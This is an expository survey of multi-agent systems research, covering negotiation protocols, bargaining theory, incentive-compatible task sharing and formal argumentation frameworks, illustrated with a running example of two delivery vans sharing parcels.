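# Argumentation, negotiation, interaction protocols, knowledge representation and planning in the study of cooperation between artificial agents

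## What cooperation between artificial agents requires

Multi-agent systems research is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs that have to take other programs into account. An *agent* is a program that chooses its own actions to pursue goals someone has given it, such as arranging meetings. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its *principal*. If the agent arranges meetings, its principal is the owner of the diary. Since about 1980 researchers have asked how agents with separate knowledge, and often with separate principals, can divide work, make deals, settle disagreements and act together. Five lines of work bear on that question: automated negotiation, automated argumentation, interaction protocols (public rules about who may send which message, and when), knowledge representation and multi-agent planning.

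### Two vans and one depot

A small delivery problem shows what each of the five is for. Two delivery agents, A and B, have different owners and start from the same depot on an east-west road. A has one parcel for an address 4 km east and another for an address 3 km west. B has one for 3 km east and one for 4 km west. Working alone, each agent drives 14 km, out and back in both directions. If A takes both eastbound parcels and B takes both westbound ones, each drives 8 km.

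In this example, kilometres saved can measure *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is for one agent. The swap is worth 6 to A and 6 to B. Representing what an agent wants with a single number needs justification, and *Multiagent Systems*, a standard textbook (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009), justifies it with a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1944. If an agent's preferences meet six conditions (one rules out preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X), then there is a utility function whose probability-weighted average ranks every gamble as the agent does. The scale is arbitrary, though. A's utilities would describe the same preferences if they were all multiplied by 1,000, so the sum of A's and B's utilities means very little.

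The field therefore relies on more modest standards. An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no change could help one agent without harming another, and the swap meets this standard. Suppose instead that A only takes B's eastern parcel, since it already drives past that address. B then drives 8 km and A still drives 14. Neither agent is worse off, but the outcome is not Pareto-efficient, because the full swap would save A 6 km without lengthening B's route. A deal is *individually rational* if it leaves no party worse off than having no deal. If B does the whole round in 16 km while A stays at the depot, the outcome is Pareto-efficient, because any reduction in B's driving would require A to drive. It is not individually rational, because B can do its own deliveries in 14 km.

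A and B have *mixed motives* because their interests partly agree (both want to drive less) and partly conflict (each wants the other to do more of the driving). Agents have a *common interest* when whatever is better for one is better for all. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give the example of two drivers approaching each other in a country without traffic rules, who need only pick the same side.

Both drivers keeping left is also a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which no agent would gain by changing its own choice alone. So is both keeping right, and the concept doesn't determine which of the two to choose. The depot example has the same problem, since A going west and B going east also means 8 km each. An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone. Shoham and Leyton-Brown describe two internet users who can each run correct software, which slows down when the network is congested,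 or defective software, which doesn't. Each has a delay of 1 millisecond if both run the correct version, and 3 if both run the defective one. If only one runs the defective version, that user has no delay and the other has a delay of 4. The defective version is faster whatever the other user does, so two rational users who meet once will both choose it and have delays of 3 milliseconds, even if they can talk beforehand.

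So far A and B have known each other's parcels. In practice neither can see into the other's van, and an agent may do better by misreporting what it has. Rules are *incentive-compatible* if each agent does best by reporting its true preferences. Suppose the depot gives an errand to the agent that asks the lower price, but pays it the price the other agent asked. If the errand costs A €5 and B asks €8, A gains nothing by misreporting its cost, because it receives €8 whether it asks €5 or €7, and loses the job if it asks €9.

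The agents at the depot can agree on a split through negotiation, and bargaining theory has a definite answer for this case. But suppose A has a report that the western road is flooded, while B has a later report that the water has gone. Negotiation won't help them work out which report defeats the other, so they need argumentation.

Then B sends the message "I can take the west." It might be an offer, a promise or a remark about spare room in the van. If B meant it as a remark, but A takes it for a promise and leaves with the eastern parcels, the western parcels don't get delivered. An interaction protocol fixes in advance what such a message counts as. Knowledge representation is needed because A has to keep track of what B knows and intends, as well as the roads. If A's reply is lost, B may not know that they have a deal, and A may not know that B doesn't know. Planning has to coordinate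 the agents' actions. The parcels must change vans before either agent leaves, and if B turns up an hour late, A has to decide whether 6 km is worth the wait.

### From one designer to many owners

In the 1970s and 1980s, when the field was called distributed AI, researchers could ignore much of this because one designer usually built all the agents. *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems* (Durfee and Rosenschein, 1994) describes a typical project, the Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed. Each of several sensing stations mapped the vehicle movements it could detect, and the stations had to merge their maps into one map of the whole area. The researchers measured how long this took, how many messages it needed and how well the network coped with lost messages and failed stations. They did not ask why a station would share its map. Similarly, in the contract net, where agents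 bid for announced tasks, the agents bid honestly because the programmer had built them to do so.

Even so, goodwill did not guarantee cooperation. Important tasks could go unclaimed because the agents best suited to them were busy with jobs that others could have done, and agents could overwhelm each other with unnecessary information. Durfee and Rosenschein compare them to people who get in each other's way while trying to help.

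Rosenschein and Genesereth (1984), in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, named the old premise the "benevolent agent assumption" and dropped it. In one of their examples, an automated secretary must agree on a schedule with another secretary while looking after its own employer's wishes. They argued that agents in such a meeting are only partly in conflict, and that the methods of the time could not handle partial conflict. In their model, each agent names the joint actions it would accept, the deal is chosen from the actions acceptable to all, and promises are binding. They proved that, under certain assumptions about the other agents' rationality, each agent has a rational set of offers that excludes any outcome worse for everybody than some alternative. Earlier work on agents that could not communicate had failed to reach the equivalent result.

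In his own history of this work, on a Hebrew University page, Rosenschein claims that the paper was the first in AI to analyse encounters between agents with game theory. He dates the arrival of mechanism design (the design of rules under which self-interested parties produce a desired result) to a 1989 paper. By August 1991 the organisers of a workshop in Kaiserslautern, *Modeling Autonomous Agents and Multi Agent Worlds* (1991), were already describing the common global goal as the concern of "classical" distributed AI.

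The research question changed more than the machinery did. Durfee and Rosenschein point to two projects in which agents build a joint plan by exchanging pieces of their local plans. Researchers on one project asked how well the method handled delayed and lost messages, while those on the other asked how well it handled agents that lie. Someone watching the systems run might not be able to tell which tradition either belonged to.

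Researchers still study both questions. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate. They add collusion, which is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, as between sellers in a market. They also point out that agents serving their principals perfectly can still end up in conflict when the principals' interests diverge, so A and B may both be entirely loyal and still drive 14 km each.

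### Kraus's case and the Cooperative AI agenda

Kraus (1997), in *Negotiation and cooperation in multi-agent environments*, shows why a theory of agents that share a goal would not be enough. She imagines companies that trade goods on the web through buyer and seller agents. Two agents of the same company share a goal, and their designer can fix the rules in advance. Agents of different companies each seek their own company's benefit, but both may gain from a deal, and their designers may be able to agree on rules for the encounter. A seller agent dealing with a human customer cannot rely on agreed rules. Methods that assume a shared goal fit only the first case, and an electronic market would consist largely of the other two. Kraus, Katia Sycara and Amir Evenchik (1998) write in *Reaching agreements through argumentation* that cooperation among self-motivated agents "cannot be taken for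 granted".

Kraus mainly argued that designers should borrow methods from other disciplines and choose among them by five features of the situation: how far the agents share goals, whether designers can agree on rules, how many agents there are, whether people take part, and what resources communication and computation require. She thought game theory suited a handful of self-interested agents. For hundreds of cooperative agents, she used equations from classical mechanics, treating delivery carriers as moving particles and freight as fixed ones. Game-theoretic models assume that the players already have utilities, but the designer of an agent has to write its utility function, a difficulty that game theorists seldom mention. For one problem about where to store data, Kraus and her colleagues had to build a complicated function from storage costs, retrieval costs and distances.

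The words "mixed motives" come from later readers of that article. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, cite it as an early argument for studying mixed-motive problems as well as those of pure common interest, and they base their own agenda on the same complaint. By their count, 10 to 15 per cent of machine learning papers' citations of multi-agent work were to work on pure conflict, such as chess and two-player poker, compared with 2 per cent in economics and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research. Pure conflict is a strange focus because it leaves nothing to cooperate about and is rare even among simple games.

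Dafoe and colleagues define Cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, "to find ways to improve their joint welfare". They take the agents' preferences as given. They call aligning a machine with its owner's preferences a "vertical" problem and mostly leave it to others. Their main focus is the "horizontal" problem of cooperation between several principals whose interests all count.

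They name four capabilities that cooperation needs, and illustrate them with self-driving cars. Understanding means grasping what others believe, want and can do, for instance whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car. Communication includes warning the vehicles behind about debris. Commitment matters when one car will make room for another only if the other can credibly promise not to stay in the lane. Institutions are the surrounding rules, such as congestion pricing. The five areas of this older research don't correspond one-to-one with the four capabilities. Negotiation uses all four, and a protocol that records promises is a means of communication, a commitment device and a small institution.

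Dafoe and colleagues place automated argumentation and negotiation in the 1990s and early 2000s, when the field moved from simulating the world to solving inherently distributed problems, such as markets and disaster response. They list knowledge representation, reasoning and planning among the areas that grew over the following two decades, although one of the works they cite there dates from 1988. The list has no separate entry for interaction protocols. They write that the difficulty of the problems has held back progress in some areas but don't name the areas, so the remark may not apply to argumentation or planning. As one might expect from researchers who describe themselves as immersed in deep learning, the only obstacle they single out is that open systems with many different kinds of agent need agents that learn.

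Since then, agents that run on large language models have multiplied, and some veterans of the field worry that the people building them haven't read the older literature. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) warn in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that decades of established principles may be only shallowly understood, or even completely abandoned. How far those principles apply to the newer agents depends a good deal on how researchers established them.

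### Proofs, simulations, people and use

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including untested ones. Kraus considers information servers in different regions, each with its own preferences about where a new batch of data should go. She and her colleagues proved that when the servers take turns making proposals and lose something with every delay, there are simple, stable strategies that lead immediately to efficient agreements. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, proved that agents can benefit from lying for some kinds of task but not for others.

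Guarantees about how agents will behave depend on assumptions that may not hold. Shoham and Leyton-Brown prove that under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a well-known payment rule, no single agent can gain by misstating how much it values an outcome. The theorem does not cover agents who collude. In their example of a vote on building a road, two agents value the road at 200 and 100, a third values its absence at 250, and the rule charges the first two 150 and 50. If those two agree to overstate their values by 50 each, the road still gets built, but they pay only 100 and nothing. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, note more broadly that classical guarantees of stability and performance typically assume that the system can be modelled and its objectives are clear. An agent built on a language model has no written utility function to which the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves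 theorem could be applied.

Simulations can help answer questions that mathematical analysis can't. Kraus and her colleagues used them to check that a procedure for forming coalitions raised the agents' benefits within a reasonable time. Researchers can also use simulations to vary the number of agents or the rate of lost messages. But whoever writes the simulation usually chooses the other agents, so the results may not hold with different ones. Dafoe and colleagues mention self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles but struggled with human drivers, who assert themselves in small ways such as inching forward at a junction.

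Kraus reports several games of Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances they are free to break, between human players and Diplomat, a program she had helped to build. Diplomat negotiated in a restricted form of natural language and showed an advantage over its human partners. This is encouraging, but a few games with one program don't show which part of its design produced the advantage, or whether the advantage would last once people had learned how the program tends to play.

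Systems in use provide evidence of whether people find a method worth using and what goes wrong when agents from unconnected designers interact. They are poor evidence about causes because there is seldom a comparison group and operators choose conditions in which failure is unlikely. Hammond and colleagues observed in 2025 that deployments of advanced multi-agent systems were rare or confined to tightly controlled settings such as automated warehouses, where a single operator can set the rules for every machine. They call for studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments.

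## What bargaining theory proves about deals between agents

The owners of two delivery vans cannot reprogram each other's agents, but they can agree in advance on the rules by which the agents will bargain. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin built a research programme on this idea and set it out in *Rules of Encounter* (1994). They imagine engineers from rival companies meeting to choose a protocol, which fixes the deals that agents may propose and the order in which they may propose them. Each company then writes its own strategy, the part of the program that picks its agent's offers.

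The engineers would want a protocol that wastes no gains, needs little computation and no central referee, and treats every manufacturer's agent alike. Zlotkin and Rosenschein add that it must be stable, meaning the recommended strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists who design rules often look for a game with only one equilibrium, because the players might otherwise settle on a bad one. Zlotkin and Rosenschein need only that a good equilibrium exists, since the engineers can agree to build it in.

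How much the rules can achieve depends on the kind of problem. In a *task-oriented domain*, such as the depot, each agent has a list of jobs it could do alone with a known amount of effort, and the agents can't get in each other's way, so they only negotiate over who does what. In a *state-oriented domain*, each agent wants to bring the world into one of a set of acceptable states, and its actions have side effects. Two robots may obstruct each other, or one may want the red block on top of the blue one while the other wants the reverse. In a *worth-oriented domain*, an agent gives every state a value instead of sorting states into successes and failures, so it can give up part of its goal in return for something else. Each kind of domain includes the previous one as a special case, and a protocol that works in one may fail in the next. The results on honesty below are for task-oriented domains.

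### The deal with the largest product

The east-west split at the depot saves each agent 6 km, so the utilities are (6, 6), with A's utility first. It is the obvious choice here, but most bargaining problems are less symmetrical and have many deals that are both Pareto-efficient and individually rational.

In 1950 John Nash found a way to choose among them by setting out conditions that a fair deal should meet. It should be individually rational and Pareto-efficient. If the situation is symmetrical, both agents should gain equally. Measuring an agent's utility in cents instead of euros, or from a different zero point, shouldn't change the outcome. Removing deals that the agents wouldn't have chosen shouldn't change it either. Nash proved that the only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two agents' gains over having no deal. This deal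 is called the *Nash bargaining solution*. At the depot it is the even split, with a product of 36.

The proof assumes that the agents can also agree to toss a weighted coin between any two deals. Each agent's utility can be rescaled so that the deal with the largest product is worth 1 to each of them. No available deal can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because a coin toss between (1, 1) and such a deal, with a small enough chance of the latter, would have a larger product. Adding imaginary deals until every pair of utilities with a sum of 2 or less is available makes the problem symmetrical, so the fair and efficient outcome is (1, 1). Removing the imaginary deals can't change that outcome.

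Using the product also avoids the problem with adding utilities. Multiplying all of A's utilities by 1,000 multiplies every product by 1,000, so the ranking of deals doesn't change.

Critics mostly dispute the condition about unavailable deals. Suppose two agents have 10 units to divide and would settle on 5 each. If B's share is then capped at 5, Nash's solution is still (5, 5), although B now gets the most it could and A gets only half of its own maximum. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky argued for a rule that gives each agent the same fraction of its best possible result. Here A would get about 6.7 and B about 3.3. Zlotkin and Rosenschein treat the Nash solution as a reasonable outcome and look for protocols that reach it, without assuming the disputed condition. They also prove that when agents in their main class of task-oriented domains may toss weighted coins, maximising the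 product always divides the total saving equally. In the depot example, the total saving is 12 km, since the agents drive 28 km separately and 16 km together.

### Conceding step by step

An agent could calculate the Nash solution directly, but the programme's best-known protocol, the *monotonic concession protocol*, more closely resembles haggling. Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, calls it a textbook example. In each round, both agents propose a deal at the same time. An agent may repeat its last proposal or switch to one that the other agent likes better. They have a deal as soon as one of them likes the other's proposal at least as much as its own, and the negotiation fails if neither concedes in a round. The negotiation must end because there are only finitely many deals.

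These rules don't determine who should concede. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had suggested that it should be the agent less willing to risk a breakdown. Suppose A's own offer would give it 10 and B's offer would give it 1. If there is a probability p that B won't budge, holding firm is worth 10 × (1 − p) to A on average, because A gets nothing if the talks fail. Accepting is worth 1, so A can afford to hold firm as long as p is no more than 0.9. In general, an agent's *risk* is

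(utility of its own offer − utility of the other's offer) ÷ utility of its own offer.

The agent with the higher risk has less to lose if the negotiation breaks down, so it holds firm. The other agent makes the smallest concession that will oblige its opponent to concede next.

Suppose the possible deals are (10, 1), (8, 4), (6, 6), (3, 8) and (1, 9), and each agent opens with the deal it likes best.

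| Round | A's offer | B's offer | A's risk | B's risk | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 1) | (1, 9) | 0.90 | 0.89 | B concedes |
| 2 | (10, 1) | (3, 8) | 0.70 | 0.88 | A concedes |
| 3 | (8, 4) | (3, 8) | 0.63 | 0.50 | B concedes |
| 4 | (8, 4) | (6, 6) | 0.25 | 0.33 | A accepts |

The agents end up with (6, 6), which has the largest product of the five deals. Algebra shows that A's risk is lower than B's exactly when A's offer has the smaller product, so the agent whose offer has the smaller product always concedes. In the table, the agents drop the offers with products 9, 10, 24 and 32, in that order, which leaves the deal with product 36.

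*Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1989) describes a flaw in the last step of Zeuthen's strategy. Suppose only two deals are left, one worth 8 to agent A and 4 to agent B, the other worth 4 to A and 8 to B. Both agents have a risk of 0.5, so both should concede. A coin toss then decides between their offers, and each gets 6 on average. But if B knows that A is about to concede, B does better to hold firm and take 8. If both agents reason this way, both get nothing. Zlotkin and Rosenschein fix this by having each agent concede with a certain probability, here two-thirds. Neither can then gain by behaving differently, but the talks fail one time in nine, and each agent averages 5.33 instead of 6.

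Endriss describes a simpler protocol from the same programme that avoids the problem. Each agent makes a single proposal, and the proposal with the larger product becomes the deal. An agent can do no better than to propose the deal it likes best among those with the largest product. This strategy is stable and efficient, so the main reason for studying step-by-step concession is that it resembles what negotiators naturally do. Agents that don't know each other's utilities can't calculate either side's risk, so their designers rely on looser concession tactics, such as conceding more as a deadline approaches.

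With three or more agents, it isn't obvious what counts as a concession, and Endriss compares seven definitions. Under the weakest, a new proposal only has to be better than the last for one of the other agents, so a negotiator could alternate forever between a proposal that suits one opponent and one that suits another.

### Lies that pay

If the agents don't know each other's tasks, they can declare them first, but an agent may gain by lying. In an example from the 1989 paper, two agents deliver letters from a post office on an 8 km ring road (counting each stretch of road in the original as 1 km). A has one letter for an address 1 km away in one direction and another for an address 3 km away in the other. B has a letter for the far side of the ring, 4 km away. Each would walk 8 km alone, and either could deliver all the letters in 8 km. Agents who declare their letters honestly toss a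 coin to decide who delivers everything, and each saves 4 km on average.

Now suppose A hides the letter for the nearer address. A seems to need only 6 km to deliver its other letter, so B can't expect A to walk all the way round the ring. B has to go to the far side anyway and can deliver A's declared letter without walking any further. A then secretly delivers the hidden letter, walking 2 km and saving 6 km, while B saves nothing.

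An agent can also gain by inventing a task. In an example from Zlotkin and Rosenschein's 1996 article, adapted here to the depot's road, both vans have a parcel for an address 1 km east and another for an address 2 km west. Working alone, each would drive 6 km. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who goes east. The van that goes east saves 4 km and the one that goes west saves 2 km, so each expects to save 3 km. But A can claim to have another parcel for an address 4 km east. B won't agree to drive that far, so A gets the eastern trip, turns round after 1 km and is certain to save 4 km.

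Both lies work because there are only a few ways to divide a handful of parcels. One remedy is an *all-or-nothing deal*, in which a weighted coin picks one agent to do everything, with odds that give both agents the same expected saving on the tasks they have declared. If A hides a letter on the ring road, it has a three-in-eight chance of walking the whole round, and otherwise it still has to deliver the hidden letter. It saves 3.75 km on average, less than the 4 km it would save by being honest. If A invents a parcel on the depot's road, its chance of doing the whole round rises from a half to three-quarters, and its expected saving falls from 3 km to 1.5 km. It also risks discovery, because B will ask for the parcel if the coin picks B.

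Whether gambling removes every temptation depends on the *cost function* c, which gives the cost of doing any set of tasks. Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish three kinds, each stricter than the one before:

- Costs are *subadditive* if doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately: c(X ∪ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y). This is true of vans that return to the depot. It isn't true of vans that can stop wherever they finish, since a trip 1 km east costs 1, a trip 1 km west costs 1, and doing both costs 3.
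- Costs are *concave* if extra tasks never cost more when an agent already has more to do: c(Y ∪ Z) − c(Y) ≤ c(X ∪ Z) − c(X) whenever Y includes X. This is true on any road network without loops.
- Costs are *modular* if only the overlap between two sets matters: c(X ∪ Y) = c(X) + c(Y) − c(X ∩ Y). One example is sending faxes, if an agent pays for each connection and can then send as many pages as it likes.

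Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that when two agents have concave costs, neither can profit from any lie or combination of lies under all-or-nothing deals, in which a lottery decides which agent does all the tasks. The result applies to A and B because their east-west road has no loops. The lottery is essential, because an agent can benefit from hiding a task under other kinds of deal, even when costs are modular.

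If costs are only subadditive, all-or-nothing deals still make it pointless to hide tasks, and a heavy enough penalty deters agents from inventing tasks they can't produce. But an agent can still gain from a *decoy*, a fake task that it can produce on demand, as a postman can by scribbling a note to any address. In one example, on a network with loops, agent A's round costs 6, agent B's costs 4 and a combined round costs 7, so if both are honest, each expects to save 1.5. A then adds a decoy that doesn't change the cost of its own round but raises the cost of the combined round to 9. This lowers A's chance of having to do the combined round from 9/14 to 11/18, and if A does have to do it, it skips the decoy. A now expects to save 6 − 7 × 11/18, or about 1.72, while B expects to save only 0.5. The lie also reduces their total expected saving from 3 to about 2.2, because B sometimes travels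 further to deliver a worthless letter. A can try this without knowing B's tasks if it knows that its own round costs more than B's.

*Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains* extends several of these results to larger groups. It divides the savings according to the Shapley value, which gives each agent its average contribution over all the orders in which agents could join the group. Decoys can still benefit the agent that uses them when costs are only subadditive, but not when costs are concave.

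### What delay does to a bargain

So far the agents have been able to negotiate for as long as they like without losing anything. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein published a model in which what the agents lose by delaying determines the deal. Two agents can share a gain of 1. One proposes a split. If the other refuses, it makes the next proposal a round later, and they keep alternating with no deadline. Each round of delay multiplies the value of any deal by a *discount factor* d between 0 and 1.

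Nash equilibrium hardly narrows down the outcome. Almost any split can be an equilibrium if B threatens to refuse anything less, even if B would be foolish to carry out the threat. Rubinstein therefore used *subgame perfect equilibrium*, which requires the strategies to be in equilibrium at every point the negotiation might reach.

Let M be the most that a proposer can get in any such equilibrium, and m the least. An agent that refuses an offer becomes the proposer one round later, so refusing is worth between dm and dM today. The current proposer can't keep more than 1 − dm and never has to accept less than 1 − dM, so M ≤ 1 − dm and m ≥ 1 − dM. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives M ≤ 1 − d + d²M, so M ≤ 1/(1 + d). The same steps for m give m ≥ 1/(1 + d). Since m ≤ M, both equal 1/(1 + d).

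With a discount factor of 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.526 and the other agent gets 0.474. They agree in the first round, although the rules set no limit on the number of rounds. As the rounds get shorter, the discount factor approaches 1 and the split approaches half each, which is the Nash solution to this problem.

Kraus and Wilkenfeld (1991), in *The Function of Time in Cooperative Negotiations*, adapted the model to dividing work. One agent has a brush, the other has paint, and they must agree on how much of a wall each will paint. The brush agent is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.8 against the paint agent's 0.9. It paints 71.4 per cent of the wall if the paint agent makes the first offer and 64.3 per cent if it makes the first offer itself, so patience matters more than going first in this example. Designers can remove the first proposer's advantage by tossing a coin in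 each round to decide who makes the offer.

An agent may also be able to leave the talks, for example to buy its own brush. This option matters most when one side gains from delay. Suppose A gains from delay because it is already using a machine that B wants to share. Kraus and Wilkenfeld find that if B can leave, the agents may still agree without delay, on terms close to what B could get by leaving. *Multiagent negotiation under time constraints* (Kraus, Wilkenfeld and Zlotkin, 1995) develops this into a general mechanism for sharing resources and tasks when some agents lose over time and others gain. The mechanism covers cases in which agents have incomplete information, and its simple, stable strategies produce efficient agreements without delay even when the environment changes.

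Results for larger groups are weaker. In *Negotiations over Time in a Multi-Agent Environment* (1991), Kraus and Wilkenfeld show for three or more agents that delay gets shorter, but that it disappears only in some cases. The servers that negotiate over where to store data can agree at once, but Kraus shows in *Automated Negotiation and Decision Making in Multiagent Environments* (2001) that the theory doesn't determine what they agree on. Stable strategies can lead immediately to any allocation that every server likes at least as well as leaving the talks. Kraus's solution is for each server to propose an allocation and for the group to adopt the one with, for instance, the largest sum of utilities.

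### When each side has a secret price

Private information can make full efficiency impossible. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that in one basic case no choice of rules can guarantee it. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2002), in *Multi-issue negotiation under time constraints*, analysed agents that bargain over several issues with incomplete information and found a unique, symmetrical equilibrium that was not always Pareto-efficient.

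Myerson and Satterthwaite considered a seller with an item worth c to it and a buyer that values the item at v. Each knows only its own number, and the possible values overlap, so neither can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. They proved that no rules can ensure that the agents trade whenever v is greater than c while also making honesty an equilibrium, leaving no type of buyer or seller worse off on average for taking part, and needing no outside subsidy. Rules under which agents lie can't do better because, by the *revelation principle*, whatever any rules achieve in equilibrium can also be achieved by rules that ask the agents for their values and make it an equilibrium to answer honestly.

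Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's value c are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the agents traded whenever v exceeded c, their combined gain would average 1/6. One way to make them honest is to charge the buyer c and pay the seller v, so that neither can influence its own price. Each then gains v − c when they trade, and together they receive 1/3 on average. The trade produces only half of that, so somebody else has to supply the other 1/6. An entry fee can't recover it, because a buyer with a value of 0 expects no gain and would stay away. Any other efficient rules that keep the agents honest must give them at least as much on average, so they also run a deficit.

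The best achievable average gain without a subsidy is 9/64, or about 84 per cent of 1/6. Agents can achieve this with a simple procedure in which both name a price and, if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4, so they trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. They miss about 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable.

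This is consistent with Zlotkin and Rosenschein's proof that honest agents can share tasks efficiently, because the settings differ. One difference is that two agents with subadditive costs know in advance that cooperation can't increase their total cost, whereas a buyer and a seller don't know whether they should trade at all. Another is that an agent that hides a parcel still has to deliver it.

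### Known utilities, unlimited reasoning and binding deals

These proofs need agents with exact utilities. Zlotkin and Rosenschein defend this requirement by arguing that game theory fits programs better than it fits people, because a designer can give a program an explicit measure of utility and consistent preferences. A program also contains a plan for what to do in every possible situation, which people rarely decide in advance. Their argument was good in 1996 but is weaker for agents built on language models. Only experiments can show whether those agents bargain rationally.

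The proofs also assume that agents can work out what every deal is worth. On a road network without loops this is easy, because the shortest round is twice the length of the roads it uses. On a general network, finding the shortest round is the travelling salesman problem, which no known method solves both exactly and quickly in all large cases. For the data servers, Kraus calls it intractable to find all the allocations they would accept, and proposes heuristic searches instead. A proof that honesty is best when agents calculate the value of deals exactly may not hold when they approximate it.

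An agent that doesn't know the worst deal its opponent would accept, but has beliefs about it, can still compute its best sequence of offers efficiently. Florijn and colleagues (2024) give an algorithm that does this in time proportional to n²D, where n is the number of possible outcomes and D is the maximum number of rounds. The sequence is optimal given the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong.

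Finally, the proofs depend on agents keeping their promises. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that someone can enforce a public agreement, and in their 1989 paper they also assume that each agent can check whether the other has delivered what it promised. If A and B split the parcels between east and west, each passes the other's address on its way to its own, so neither saves any distance by breaking its word. The all-or-nothing deal makes honesty the better choice, but it also creates a new reason to cheat, because the agent that loses the toss owes a 16 km round and could save 2 km by delivering only its own parcels.

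Repeated dealings can partly replace enforcement. If the vans meet every day and B refuses to cooperate again after a breach, A gains 2 km today by backing out but loses an average of 6 km on every later day. Keeping the deal is worthwhile as long as A values a kilometre saved tomorrow at least a quarter as much as one saved today. Agents that meet only once need a third party to enforce the deal.

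## How formal argumentation settles disagreements

Bargaining can't settle whether the western road is still flooded, so A and B need a way to compare the reasons for each view. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) proposed the model on which much of the later research builds.

### Arguments and attacks

An *argumentation framework* is a set of arguments together with a record of which argument attacks which. Dung leaves out the content of the arguments, so only the pattern of attacks matters. Suppose A and B have put forward four arguments:

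- a: The western road is flooded, according to A's report.
- b: The western road is clear, according to B's report.
- c: The western parcels should wait until tomorrow, because no van can get through.
- d: The agents should split the parcels between east and west today, because that saves 12 km.

Here a and b attack each other, b attacks c, and c attacks d.

A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks itself or another member. A set *defends* an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is *admissible*. The set {a, d} is conflict-free but not admissible, because c attacks d and neither a nor d attacks c. The set {a} is admissible, because a attacks the only argument that attacks it.

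Dung uses these ideas to define several kinds of *extension*, a set of arguments that a rational agent could accept together:

- The *grounded extension* is the most cautious. It starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds every argument they defend, and repeats this until there is nothing to add.
- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that isn't part of any larger admissible set.
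- A *stable extension* is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

At the depot, the grounded extension is empty because every argument has an attacker. The two preferred extensions, {a, c} and {b, d}, are also stable. One is A's view of the morning and the other is B's. Both are coherent, and the framework provides no basis for choosing between them.

Now suppose A finds that B's report is about a different road with the same name. This new argument, e, attacks b, and nothing attacks e. The grounded extension therefore contains e, along with a and c, because e attacks their only attacker. It excludes d because c attacks d. The result, {e, a, c}, is also the only preferred extension and the only stable one, so a cautious agent and a bold one would both accept it. If neither agent had found an argument like e, they would still have had two coherent positions and would have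 needed more information or a coin toss to choose between them.

Every framework has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension, but it may have no stable extension. For example, if three agents in a circle each argue that the next one's sensor is broken, the only admissible set is the empty set, which isn't stable because it doesn't attack any of the three arguments. Dung used the problem of matching couples so that no two people would rather be with each other than with their partners to show that such cases can be meaningful, although some researchers thought that a knowledge base without a stable extension must contain a mistake.

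An argument can also belong to every preferred extension without being in the grounded one. Suppose a lorry has broken down, and one report says it is on a bridge while another says it is in a tunnel. The usual route uses both. The reports attack each other, and each attacks the argument for the usual route, which attacks the argument for a detour. The grounded extension is empty, but the argument for the detour is in both preferred extensions because the lorry blocks the usual route in either case.

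Dung accepted that nobody could formally prove a theory of argument correct. He supported his own theory by showing that many existing logics for drawing provisional conclusions were special cases of it, and that stable extensions match a solution von Neumann and Morgenstern had proposed for games with many players.

### Turning a framework into a conversation

The definitions assume that all the arguments are given in advance, but agents usually produce them in turns. In one simple game that connects the two, a proponent puts forward an argument, an opponent attacks it, and they then take turns attacking the argument just made. The proponent may not repeat an argument, and a player with no move left loses. In a finite framework, an argument is in the grounded extension exactly when its proponent can win whatever the opponent does. Suppose A opens with a and B replies with b. Without e, A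 could only repeat a, so A loses. With e, A can attack b and B has no reply, so A wins.

Most conversations have looser rules and other purposes. *Dialogue Games in Multi-Agent Systems* (McBurney and Parsons, 2002) reviews protocols that use a classification by the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, which divides dialogues into six types by what the participants know at the start and what they want.

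| Type | What happens | Example at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | One agent asks another for something it expects the other to know | B asks how many parcels A has |
| Inquiry | Agents look together for an answer that none of them has | Is the road open? |
| Persuasion | One agent tries to make another accept a claim | A argues that B's report is about another road |
| Negotiation | Agents divide something scarce | Who drives how far? |
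| Deliberation | Agents decide what to do | What if the road is closed all week? |
| Eristic | Agents quarrel instead of fighting | Who is to blame for yesterday's late parcel? |

Real conversations mix these types. A sale may begin with questions, move on to persuasion and end in haggling. Participants may also have goals other than the one the type suggests. McBurney and Parsons (2009), in *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation*, point out that an agent may enter a negotiation to delay a deal, gather information or signal something to a third party.

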